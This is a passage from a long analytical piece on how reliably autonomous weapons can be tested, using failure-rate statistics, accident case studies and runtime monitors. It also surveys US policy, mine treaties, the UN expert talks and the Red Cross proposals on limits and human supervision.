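The rule comes from calculating how likely an unreliable weapon is to pass every trial by luck. A weapon that fails each trial with probability *p* passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so a weapon with a true failure rate of 3/*n* or higher has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing every trial.

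Three hundred flawless trials rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 flawless trials, which would take just over four years at 20 flights a day. If the weapon fails once during testing, about 47,000 trials are needed.

Testing the limits separately can greatly reduce the number of flights needed. Suppose an army wants to show that fewer than 1 flight in 10,000 will end with a drone mistaking a lorry outside its area for a target and attacking it. Testing this directly takes 30,000 flights. But 300 flawless flights could show that the seeker makes this mistake less than 1 time in 100, and 300 more, each with a target outside the boundary, could show that the boundary fails less than 1 time in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, they will coincide on fewer than 1 flight in 10,000, so the army needs only 600 flights to show this.

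Testing can't be reduced this way if one cause can make both the seeker and the boundary fail. For example, if computer overload causes a tenth of the seeker's mistakes and also stops the computer checking the boundary, the boundary will fail in at least a tenth of the cases where the seeker is wrong. Flying 300 tests without an overload would not reveal this.

The method also doesn't work for a target list on a drone with learned target recognition. The list fails whenever the recognition fails, so testing it means measuring how often the software is wrong, which again requires the 30,000 trials.

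### From the test range to a war

A failure rate that sounds low can still be unacceptable. In Scharre's example, officials would probably refuse to deploy a weapon with a 1 in 10 chance of attacking its own side, but might reasonably think it safe if tests had verified a chance of 1 in 10,000. Yet over a million encounters with friendly forces, the lower rate would still mean about 100 attacks on them. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

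Patriot's two shootdowns come to a rate of about one per million observations or lower, far below 1 in 10,000, but army investigators still found its record unacceptable. To prove a rate of one in a million beforehand, testers would have needed about three million trials without a failure.

All these calculations assume that encounters in war are like random repeats of the trials, but in practice the conditions differ. Suppose a seeker passes 30,000 trials, none of them in smoke. If 5 percent of its wartime encounters happen in smoke, and it makes a mistake in 2 percent of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate the trials seemed to rule out.

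An enemy who notices the weakness will make more smoke, and if every encounter happens in smoke, the failure rate rises to 1 in 50. Hall (2017) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that operators were finding it increasingly hard to predict how a system would perform against an adversary that adapts.

Mistakes also come in clusters. A drone that misidentifies one snow-covered lorry may well misidentify most of them. This clustering also occurs on a test range, so testers overstate their evidence if they count a single flight past 100 parked lorries as 100 independent trials.

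Users can also take a weapon outside the conditions it was tested in. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb that engineers designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews who needed to hit moving vehicles worked out how to do it with this bomb. People will want to adapt autonomous weapons in the same way, but no crew will be steering them to make up for conditions the tests didn't cover.

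Testers can't try every combination of weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other factors. By the guidebook's estimate, there could easily be billions or trillions of combinations.

### Accidents that nobody thought to test for

Perrow argues that some systems will eventually have serious accidents. This argument, known as normal accident theory, explains why some failures will get past even careful testers. His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

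In Scharre's summary, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, which blocked their water. A repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck relief valve.

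Each of these faults was simple enough to prevent, but nobody had foreseen the combination. The plant was also tightly coupled, so trouble spread before anyone could understand it. Designers often can't say how rare such accidents will be, because they don't know which combinations of faults could cause them.

Like the emergency pumps and the relief valve, which were safety equipment, a weapon's timer or boundary check could interact with other parts in unexpected ways.

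Complex software makes such surprises more likely. According to a 2004 book cited by Scharre, rigorous testing had in some cases cut errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the more than 20 million lines in the F-35 fighter would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most of these might never cause problems, but nobody would know which ones could.

### Organisations with very few accidents

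Some researchers are more optimistic than Perrow because they have found organisations that run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. People in these "high-reliability organisations" are highly trained, expect things to go wrong, and learn from near misses.

The US Navy's submarine service is Scharre's main example. Between 1915 and 1963, the navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, an average of one every three years. After losing the last of these, USS Thresher, it began SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on each submarine's design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 the navy had lost only one more, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

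At the old rate, the navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years. The improvement is too large to be luck, though better technology may explain some of it. Even so, 40 years without losing a certified submarine show only that the loss rate is below about one every 13 years, by the rule of three.

Scharre doubts that armed forces could apply the same discipline to all autonomous weapons. The American submarine service is a small, specialised community, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Nuclear weapons receive special care too, yet in 2007 an American bomber crew flew six of them across the country without knowing they were on board. The weapons sat unsecured on the aircraft until the next day.

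SUBSAFE and Perrow's theory are compatible, because a good organisation can make accidents much rarer without eliminating them. But an organisation needs time to learn from near misses, and a unit that receives a new kind of drone every few months has little time to do so.

### Who estimates the failure rate

When a failure is too rare to measure, people have to estimate its probability, and their role in an organization can affect their estimate. The physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that, at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

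NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle's 25th flight. The 24 earlier flights could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 8, so the managers' confidence can't have come from the flight record. NASA lost Columbia in 2003, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which suggests that the engineers were much closer to the true rate.

Anyone approving a weapon should therefore ask its engineers directly for their estimate and the evidence for it. A wide gap between their figure and their managers' is a good reason to plan for the worst case instead of relying on either estimate.

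### Trying to make the limits fail

The Department of Defense guidebook describes "failure path testing", in which testers deliberately cause problems and see whether the system recovers or fails in a controlled way. They can feed it invalid data, alter its sensor readings, slow or cut its network, crash its software, or use up its memory. In adversarial testing, simulated enemies look for weaknesses to exploit.

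The table gives examples of how testers might apply these methods to a weapon's limits.

| Limit | What testers could do | What the test could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area | Supply false position signals near the boundary | An error that also affects the backup navigation |
| Time | Freeze the main computer in flight | A planner who enters the wrong time |
| Number of attacks | Restart the computer after an attack and offer another target | A fault in how several weapons share a total |
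| Targets | Add decoys, civilian vehicles and bad weather | A harmless object that nobody thought to include |
| Loss-of-link behaviour | Cut the link at different moments, or make it slow and intermittent | An enemy who sends false commands over a working link |

Restarting the computer is a useful test because an attack counter might reset to zero. Testing with a slow link may also reveal more than testing with a dead one, because if a few messages still get through, the drone may not detect that it has lost its supervisor, even though a command to stop would arrive too late.

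The Three Mile Island accident is a reason to test faults in combination as well as one at a time. With 50 possible faults, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Testers can run many of these tests automatically in simulation, but a simulation includes only the interactions its designers knew about.

A separate program can also enforce some of the limits. The guidebook calls this "runtime assurance". The program monitors the rest of the system and takes over if the system is about to do something unsafe. It is easier to check than learned software because it follows fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same response. If the program is small enough, engineers may be able to prove mathematically that it always follows its rules.

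Such a proof might show that the drone will never attack when its estimated position is outside the boundary, but not that the estimate is right. The guidebook also warns that defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it continuously is difficult. Weapons pose the further problem of what the program should do when it takes over, since a munition already diving at a lorry may have nowhere safe to go.

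Testers should record every time the monitoring program takes over. Suppose a drone makes 500 flights without a wrong attack, but the program had to prevent one on 20 of them. "No failures in 500 flights" would be true but misleading, because the drone's own software went wrong on 1 flight in 25. The monitoring program was needed on only those 20 flights, and 20 successes can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10.

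### Retesting after an update

A software update can make much of this evidence out of date, because the 30,000 flawless flights tested the earlier version. If a manufacturer updates a drone every month and the test range can manage only 1,000 flights a month, no version will have enough flights to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

The guidebook recommends automatically rerunning the old failure tests after each code change. These tests can show that an update has brought back a known fault, but they are less likely to find a new one. Code changes affect physical limits much less, since an update can't increase the number of missiles the drone carries.

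Learned software needs fresh test data too. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, requires a set of test data that shares nothing with the training data. Testers keep it from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the software to do well on those particular examples. The set must include unfamiliar conditions and is expected to grow. Adding data is sensible because developers learn a little about the hidden data each time they see how their software scored.

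The manual also tells testers to watch for gradual changes in the data the system receives in service, and to support ways of reverting the system to an earlier version or switching it to a safer mode if it performs badly. When issued in December 2024, the manual did not cover reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error) or generative AI, because test procedures for them were not yet mature.

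Software that keeps learning in the field is even harder to test. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its testers never saw that behaviour, which could cause serious problems on other brown ground.

AI also writes some of the code. Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and developers must record which AI models and versions they used. If one of those models introduced an error, the record could help testers find other code with the same problem.

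### Pressure to test faster

The guidebook accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the worst failures are very rare, so it recommends continuing to test weapons after they enter service. This is reasonable if the limits are tight while there is little evidence, but it can become an excuse for deploying a weapon too early.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its main directive on autonomous weapons, which sets the procedure for approving them. Senator Ruben Gallego asked in a letter how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm if the new version shortened testing (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

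Another memorandum, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, applies to systems that defend against drones. It tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk, and to use temporary or conditional approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. If they don't act on an approval request within 30 days, it goes to the defence secretary's office. They don't have to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk.

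Skipping a review that would repeat an earlier one saves time and loses little, but it is hard to decide which changes are material. A developer might retrain a seeker on a few thousand new images and consider the change routine, even though the seeker now handles snow differently. With learned software, developers may need to run a test to find out whether a change was material.

In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare for a new autonomous warfare command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies one task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give authority over operational testing to a similar new command. People who will use a weapon know a lot about the conditions it will face. But if their success depends on deploying it quickly,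 they may judge it too favorably, as NASA's managers did with the shuttle.

The project's leaders wrote in October that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat tests a weapon against a real enemy, which no range can fully imitate, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. A drone's successes are easier to see than its mistakes, and a failure shared across the drones may first appear after the military has bought thousands.

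### Reading an approval file

If a loitering munition completes 2,000 trials without a failure, that result does not support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 10,000. It rules out only rates above about 1 in 670.

The officer then learns that 1,900 of the trials were simulations. The 100 real flights rule out only rates above 3 in 100. They all took place in dry weather and lasted 20 minutes each, while the planned mission lasts two hours. Stumborg and colleagues want planners to check that a mission's length and area don't invalidate the earlier risk assessment, and this mission's length probably does.

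The developer has updated the software twice since the flights, and nobody has repeated them. No flight went near the edge of the permitted area or lost its link, so the file contains no evidence that those limits work. The failure rate came from the programme's manager, and the file has no estimate from the engineers. Officials have renewed the temporary approval twice without asking for new trials.

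The munition may still work as intended, but the officer has almost no evidence about its software and should assume it could fail anywhere within its fuel range. If the planned launch of 40 could do unacceptable harm under that assumption, the officer can ask for more tests, send fewer munitions or move the launch to somewhere with fewer people in range.

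## What military policy and international rules require

The officer with the weak approval file can refuse to launch 40 munitions, but few rules specify how long a munition may search or how many may fly at once. International humanitarian law requires people who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that these duties already apply to autonomous weapons. The duties don't set numerical limits on how long a weapon may operate, how large an area it may cover or how many attacks it may make.

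Treaties on mines and torpedoes contain a few numerical limits. Like autonomous weapons, mines and torpedoes keep acting after the people who released them have left, and states dealt with this mainly by limiting how long the weapons stay dangerous.

### Mines and torpedoes

The Hague Convention of 1907 on automatic contact mines covers sea mines that explode when a ship touches them. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. The convention also requires torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed their target.

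The rule on drifting mines is an early example of required loss-of-link behaviour, because the hour starts only when control ends. The rule also limits the area a mine can threaten, since a two-knot current carries it less than four kilometres in an hour.

The convention is much less strict about anchored mines, which can stay live for months. States must do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If the mines are no longer under surveillance, the state that laid them must warn shipping about the danger zone as soon as military needs allow.

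By the Second World War, navies had mines that reacted to a ship's magnetism or noise, which the convention's rules on contact mines did not cover. Those rules would not cover CAPTOR either, although the convention would require the torpedo it released to become harmless after a miss.

States were more exact in 1996, when they agreed Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. It sets figures for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 percent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it inoperable, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. (A separate treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines outright for the states that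 have joined it.)

The protocol therefore requires two time limits, and the second can be a physical limit that still works if the self-destruct mechanism fails. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, a mine can meet the 1 in 1,000 standard with a self-destruct mechanism that fails 1 time in 10 and a backup that fails 1 time in 100. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 trials without a failure to support the 1 in 10 rate and about 300 to support the 1 in 100 rate, compared with about 3,000 to test the two together.

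The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is vaguer. They need a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with a backup that stops them working once they no longer serve their military purpose.

Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand can leave out the timer if they mark, fence and monitor the area to keep civilians out. The protocol therefore allows guards as an alternative to a time limit. The guards watch for people entering the area, but they can't stop a mine from exploding under someone who gets in.

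### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It sets conditions for designing, testing and approving autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them.

Under the 2023 version, testing must show that a weapon completes its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. The 2012 version mentioned only the time frame. A weapon that can't stay within these limits must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

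A weapon with a working communications link can meet this requirement by having a human operator who can stop it. The Harpy has no such link, so it could comply only by ending the engagement.

The directive requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intends, but it doesn't require those limits to be tight. If a commander intends a munition to search 5,000 square kilometres for nine hours, one that reliably stays within those bounds satisfies the wording on time and area. The commander, the lawyers and whoever approves the weapon decide whether nine hours is too long.

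The requirements for supervision are weaker. Operators must have a readily understandable display, feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, but nobody has to watch it constantly. The general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no agreed definition. Tan recalls that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander could meet the standard by making every judgement before launch.

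A Pentagon rule dating from 2012 says that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not start choosing its own targets when communications fail. This rules out the fail-deadly setting for any weapon approved only as semi-autonomous. A military that wants drones to choose their own targets when jammed has to seek approval for them as autonomous weapons.

### Senior review and its exemptions

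Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A slightly different group of the same rank must do the same before units receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
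- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle at close quarters against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that target equipment in order to defend deployed unmanned vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The second exemption fits Phalanx and similar defences. It depends on both supervision and limits, but the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a reason not to rely much on supervision.

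The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles is harder to justify. An armed drone boat near a hostile coast might fire at a small craft that comes too close. The craft counts as equipment, but it may have fishermen in it, and even an accurate shot could start a conflict if the two countries were at peace. A reviewer would want to know where the boat will patrol and whether its weapons will be live before any fighting starts.

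A munition like LOCAAS, which searched for launchers on its own, fits none of these exemptions. The directive therefore requires the most senior review for weapons whose specific targets are least directly chosen by people. That is sensible, but the reviewers approve a type of weapon, and much of the danger depends on where commanders later use it and how many they use.

### The 2026 memorandum and the new targeting doctrine

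In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A newer version may have replaced the 2023 wording, so it is worth checking before relying on it.

The memorandum requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, but also to make sure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

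That is close to a definition of real-time supervision. A strict reading would exclude an AI-guided munition that has no communications link, making the updated directive stricter than the 2023 version. Officials who wanted faster adoption probably didn't mean to give up weapons that keep working under jamming, and the phrase "as needed" lets them avoid the strict reading.

The memorandum doesn't mention limits on targets, area, time or number of attacks. It defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside intended conditions, which is a different aim from limiting what the weapon can do. An engineer who wants robustness tries to build a seeker that works in snow, while a planner who relies on limits keeps the weapon out of snow until someone has tested it there.

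Another clause prohibits any company from having the ability to disable or materially change an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off its weapons during a war. But a manufacturer that discovered the same failure in thousands of drones would need official approval before it could halt them, and the drones might be flying in the meantime.

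The American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes current systems in which a human initiates actions and future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg report on NDTV. This change would move the human from being in the loop to being on the loop.

The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply those guidelines. The new edition also has more on reducing harm to civilians. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children.

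A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The navy's Phalanx guns do both in automatic mode, so the statement can be true only if "AI" excludes software that follows written rules. Assurances about AI are therefore little help in finding out which weapons can fire without approval.

### How many tanks make one target

Whether a rule applies often depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan thinks the word "particular" probably excludes broad categories such as any armoured vehicle, but finds no clear limit on how loosely an operator may define a group.

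In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

The distances involved are a reason to treat this as an autonomous search. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the scattered tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. Other tanks in that circle may belong to another unit, or have surrendered. The drones can't distinguish the tanks the commander meant, because camera images don't show which formation a tank belongs to. A rule that the selection expires when the formation breaks up would settle the question, but it would also let the tanks escape by scattering.

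A group of governmental experts in Geneva faced a similar question during three years of work on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded on the last day how the group understood its definition of these weapons. The group took a specific group of targets to mean one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if people give it only a category and it works out which objects to attack.

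On this reading, the definition covers a Harpy. It also covers a Brimstone searching a kill box for vehicles, even though people have chosen the box, but not a Tomahawk on its way to one building.

The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its main purpose. It would therefore cover weapons that have an autonomous mode their owners don't use. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company's head said in 2023 that they leave the final decision to attack to an operator. Covering such weapons seems right, because the setting is easy to change.

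### The UN draft of December 2025

The most detailed international text on limits is the *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft by the expert group (GGE on LAWS). The group had agreed to it only provisionally, and nothing in it was binding.

Its central rule would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires in the circumstances of the attack. More specifically, states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. These are the four limits of bounded autonomy, and the group's 2023 report had already listed most of them.

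The draft treats them as limits on "the scale of the operation", which is helpful because that phrase could cover a whole launch. A limit on each weapon would do little if 300 drones had the same fault. But the draft doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each weapon or to the whole launch, so a government could claim to comply by limiting each drone to one warhead.

Two other measures address ways that limits fail. A weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning as it operates. States should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This review would cover a seeker that developers have retrained, if they recognise the change as significant.

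Under the draft's provision on supervision, states should make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A Harpy with a reliable self-destruct mechanism would therefore comply without a communications link. Allowing either option is reasonable for a weapon over open sea but much too permissive for one over a town, where a self-destruct timer would not stop an attack on the wrong vehicle ten minutes into the search.

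The draft also includes measures to improve supervision, such as understandable interfaces, training and efforts to reduce automation bias. These are general, and none would require an army to show that its crews catch faults.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as significantly weaker than earlier drafts and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. It no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and it now covers only IHL rather than international law in general.

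The December draft required states to take the rules into account during design and development. The loss of that requirement matters because designers set a weapon's physical limits. If a rule applies only to use, the burden falls on an officer who may have no way to tighten the limits of the weapon they received.

Dropping predictability also matters because anyone who sets a limit relies on a prediction. Part of the idea remained. When In den Bosch presented the report a week later, he said it required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. The December draft was stricter because it called on states to ensure that people actually understand them.

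It is less clear what happened to the four limits. Neither Human Rights Watch's summary nor In den Bosch's presentation names them, although In den Bosch referred to "relevant measures" for exercising control. On 3 September he had told delegates that one provision in his revised draft was essentially the language of the 2023 report, clarified to make it workable, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He may well have meant the provision on limits, but delegates kept changing the text for another day and a half.

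By then, In den Bosch had already removed another provision, which appeared in the December draft and was directed against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations had objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but accepted it for the sake of agreement.

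Türkiye joined the consensus with its own reading of the report. Its delegate said that references to control and judgement should not be taken to require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that a weapon could act autonomously, including to protect itself, within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier. This amounts to a preference for limits over supervision. That is reasonable for a weapon with tight parameters, but authorising self-protection in advance is risky for a drone near a border.

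### What the Red Cross wants

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for international humanitarian law (IHL), has called for both limits on autonomous weapons and effective human supervision of them. The limits would apply to the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which militaries use the weapons, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. The people supervising a weapon would have to be able to intervene and deactivate it in time.

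In a paper for the expert group's final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly. It also recommended limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A bridge or a civilian lorry can become a lawful target because of how an army uses it, but it is not military by nature.

This limit suits seekers because they detect what an object is, not how an army is using it. It would have forbidden letting software choose a target at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It wouldn't protect patients in a hospital with a military radar on its roof, because the radar would still be a permitted target.

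Weapons already in service would have difficulty meeting the supervision requirement the ICRC has requested. A cruise missile with no return link might be exempt because people chose its target, but a Harpy could not comply without a redesign. CAPTOR would also have had difficulty complying, although it was one of the safest autonomous weapons ever built. Exempting weapons used in almost empty environments would reduce civilian protection only slightly and might win over some of the states that object to the requirement.

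The table compares what the different rules and proposals demand.

| Rule or proposal | Limits set in advance | Supervision while the weapon acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hague Convention (1907) | An hour for drifting mines; torpedoes harmless after a miss | Not required, but the hour starts only when control ends |
| Amended Protocol II (1996) | 30 and 120 days for scattered anti-personnel mines | Guards and fences, if hand-laid anti-personnel mines have no timer |
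| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Time and area that match the commander's intentions | Not constant; a condition of some exemptions from senior review |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | None | Apparently, through the word "controllable" |
| UN draft (December 2025) | Targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Timely deactivation or a self-destruct or similar mechanism |
| ICRC | Targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use | Yes, with timely intervention and deactivation |

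Only the two old treaties give figures. Every modern text leaves somebody to decide how long is too long.

### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 states wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them could block the plan.

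Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. The expert group has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, which could include a binding protocol, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

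The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes a campaigner who called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Both descriptions are fair, because states have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but a commander planning a search in 2027 will have no new international rule to follow.

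Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines after consensus in the CCW produced only Amended Protocol II. In October, a UN General Assembly committee passed a resolution in which 163 states, by the ICRC's count, called for negotiating an instrument. The United States and Russia never joined the mine ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind two of the countries whose weapons matter most, although it might make such weapons harder to sell and to defend in public.

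### Is existing law enough?

Both sides agree that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions. Its delegate said these weapons can reduce harm, that human control over them is important, and that each state should decide what form it takes. ThePrint reports that the United States also considers existing law sufficient.

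There is a good argument for this, whatever the motives of the states developing the weapons. A mine in deep water needs different safeguards from a drone over a road, so a single detailed rule would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Detailed rules also become outdated, as the Hague rules on contact mines did. And if autonomous weapons do make fewer mistakes than soldiers, more civilians would die under a treaty that kept the weapons out of use.

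States that want a treaty answer that general duties leave too much open to interpretation. One commander could let a munition operate over a coast for six minutes, another could let the same munition operate there for nine hours, and both could claim to have taken feasible precautions. Austria warned the September meeting that a multitude of national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), wants constraints before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

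A commander who sends a munition to search a busy road is responsible for that decision, and the December draft states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This narrows the accountability gap that some also see in IHL, which places duties on states and people but not on machines. Responsibility is harder to assign when a commander sets careful limits based on honest tests and the weapon exceeds those limits. People may then have died without anyone having committed a crime. A treaty wouldn't change that by itself, but it could give investigators a definite question to answer, such as whether the munition flew for longer than the rules allowed.

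The history of mines supports the states that want more than general duties. IHL already protected civilians in 1996, but states still decided that scattered mines needed numerical time limits. Time is a good measure of a mine's danger because the mine stays where it lands. It is a weaker measure for a searching weapon, since a short flight over a fishing ground can be riskier than a long one over open sea. A universal maximum search time would therefore often restrict the wrong missions.

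The drafters could leave the length of each search to commanders and borrow a different part of the mine rules, requiring every autonomous weapon to have two independent ways of stopping, one of them physical, with a maximum failure rate for the pair. This would suit a munition without a link, and it would not depend on how well the seeker recognises trucks. It would also be easier to check than a rule about supervision, because an inspector can run down the batteries in a sample of weapons and count how many still work, but can't tell from examining a drone whether its operator was paying attention.
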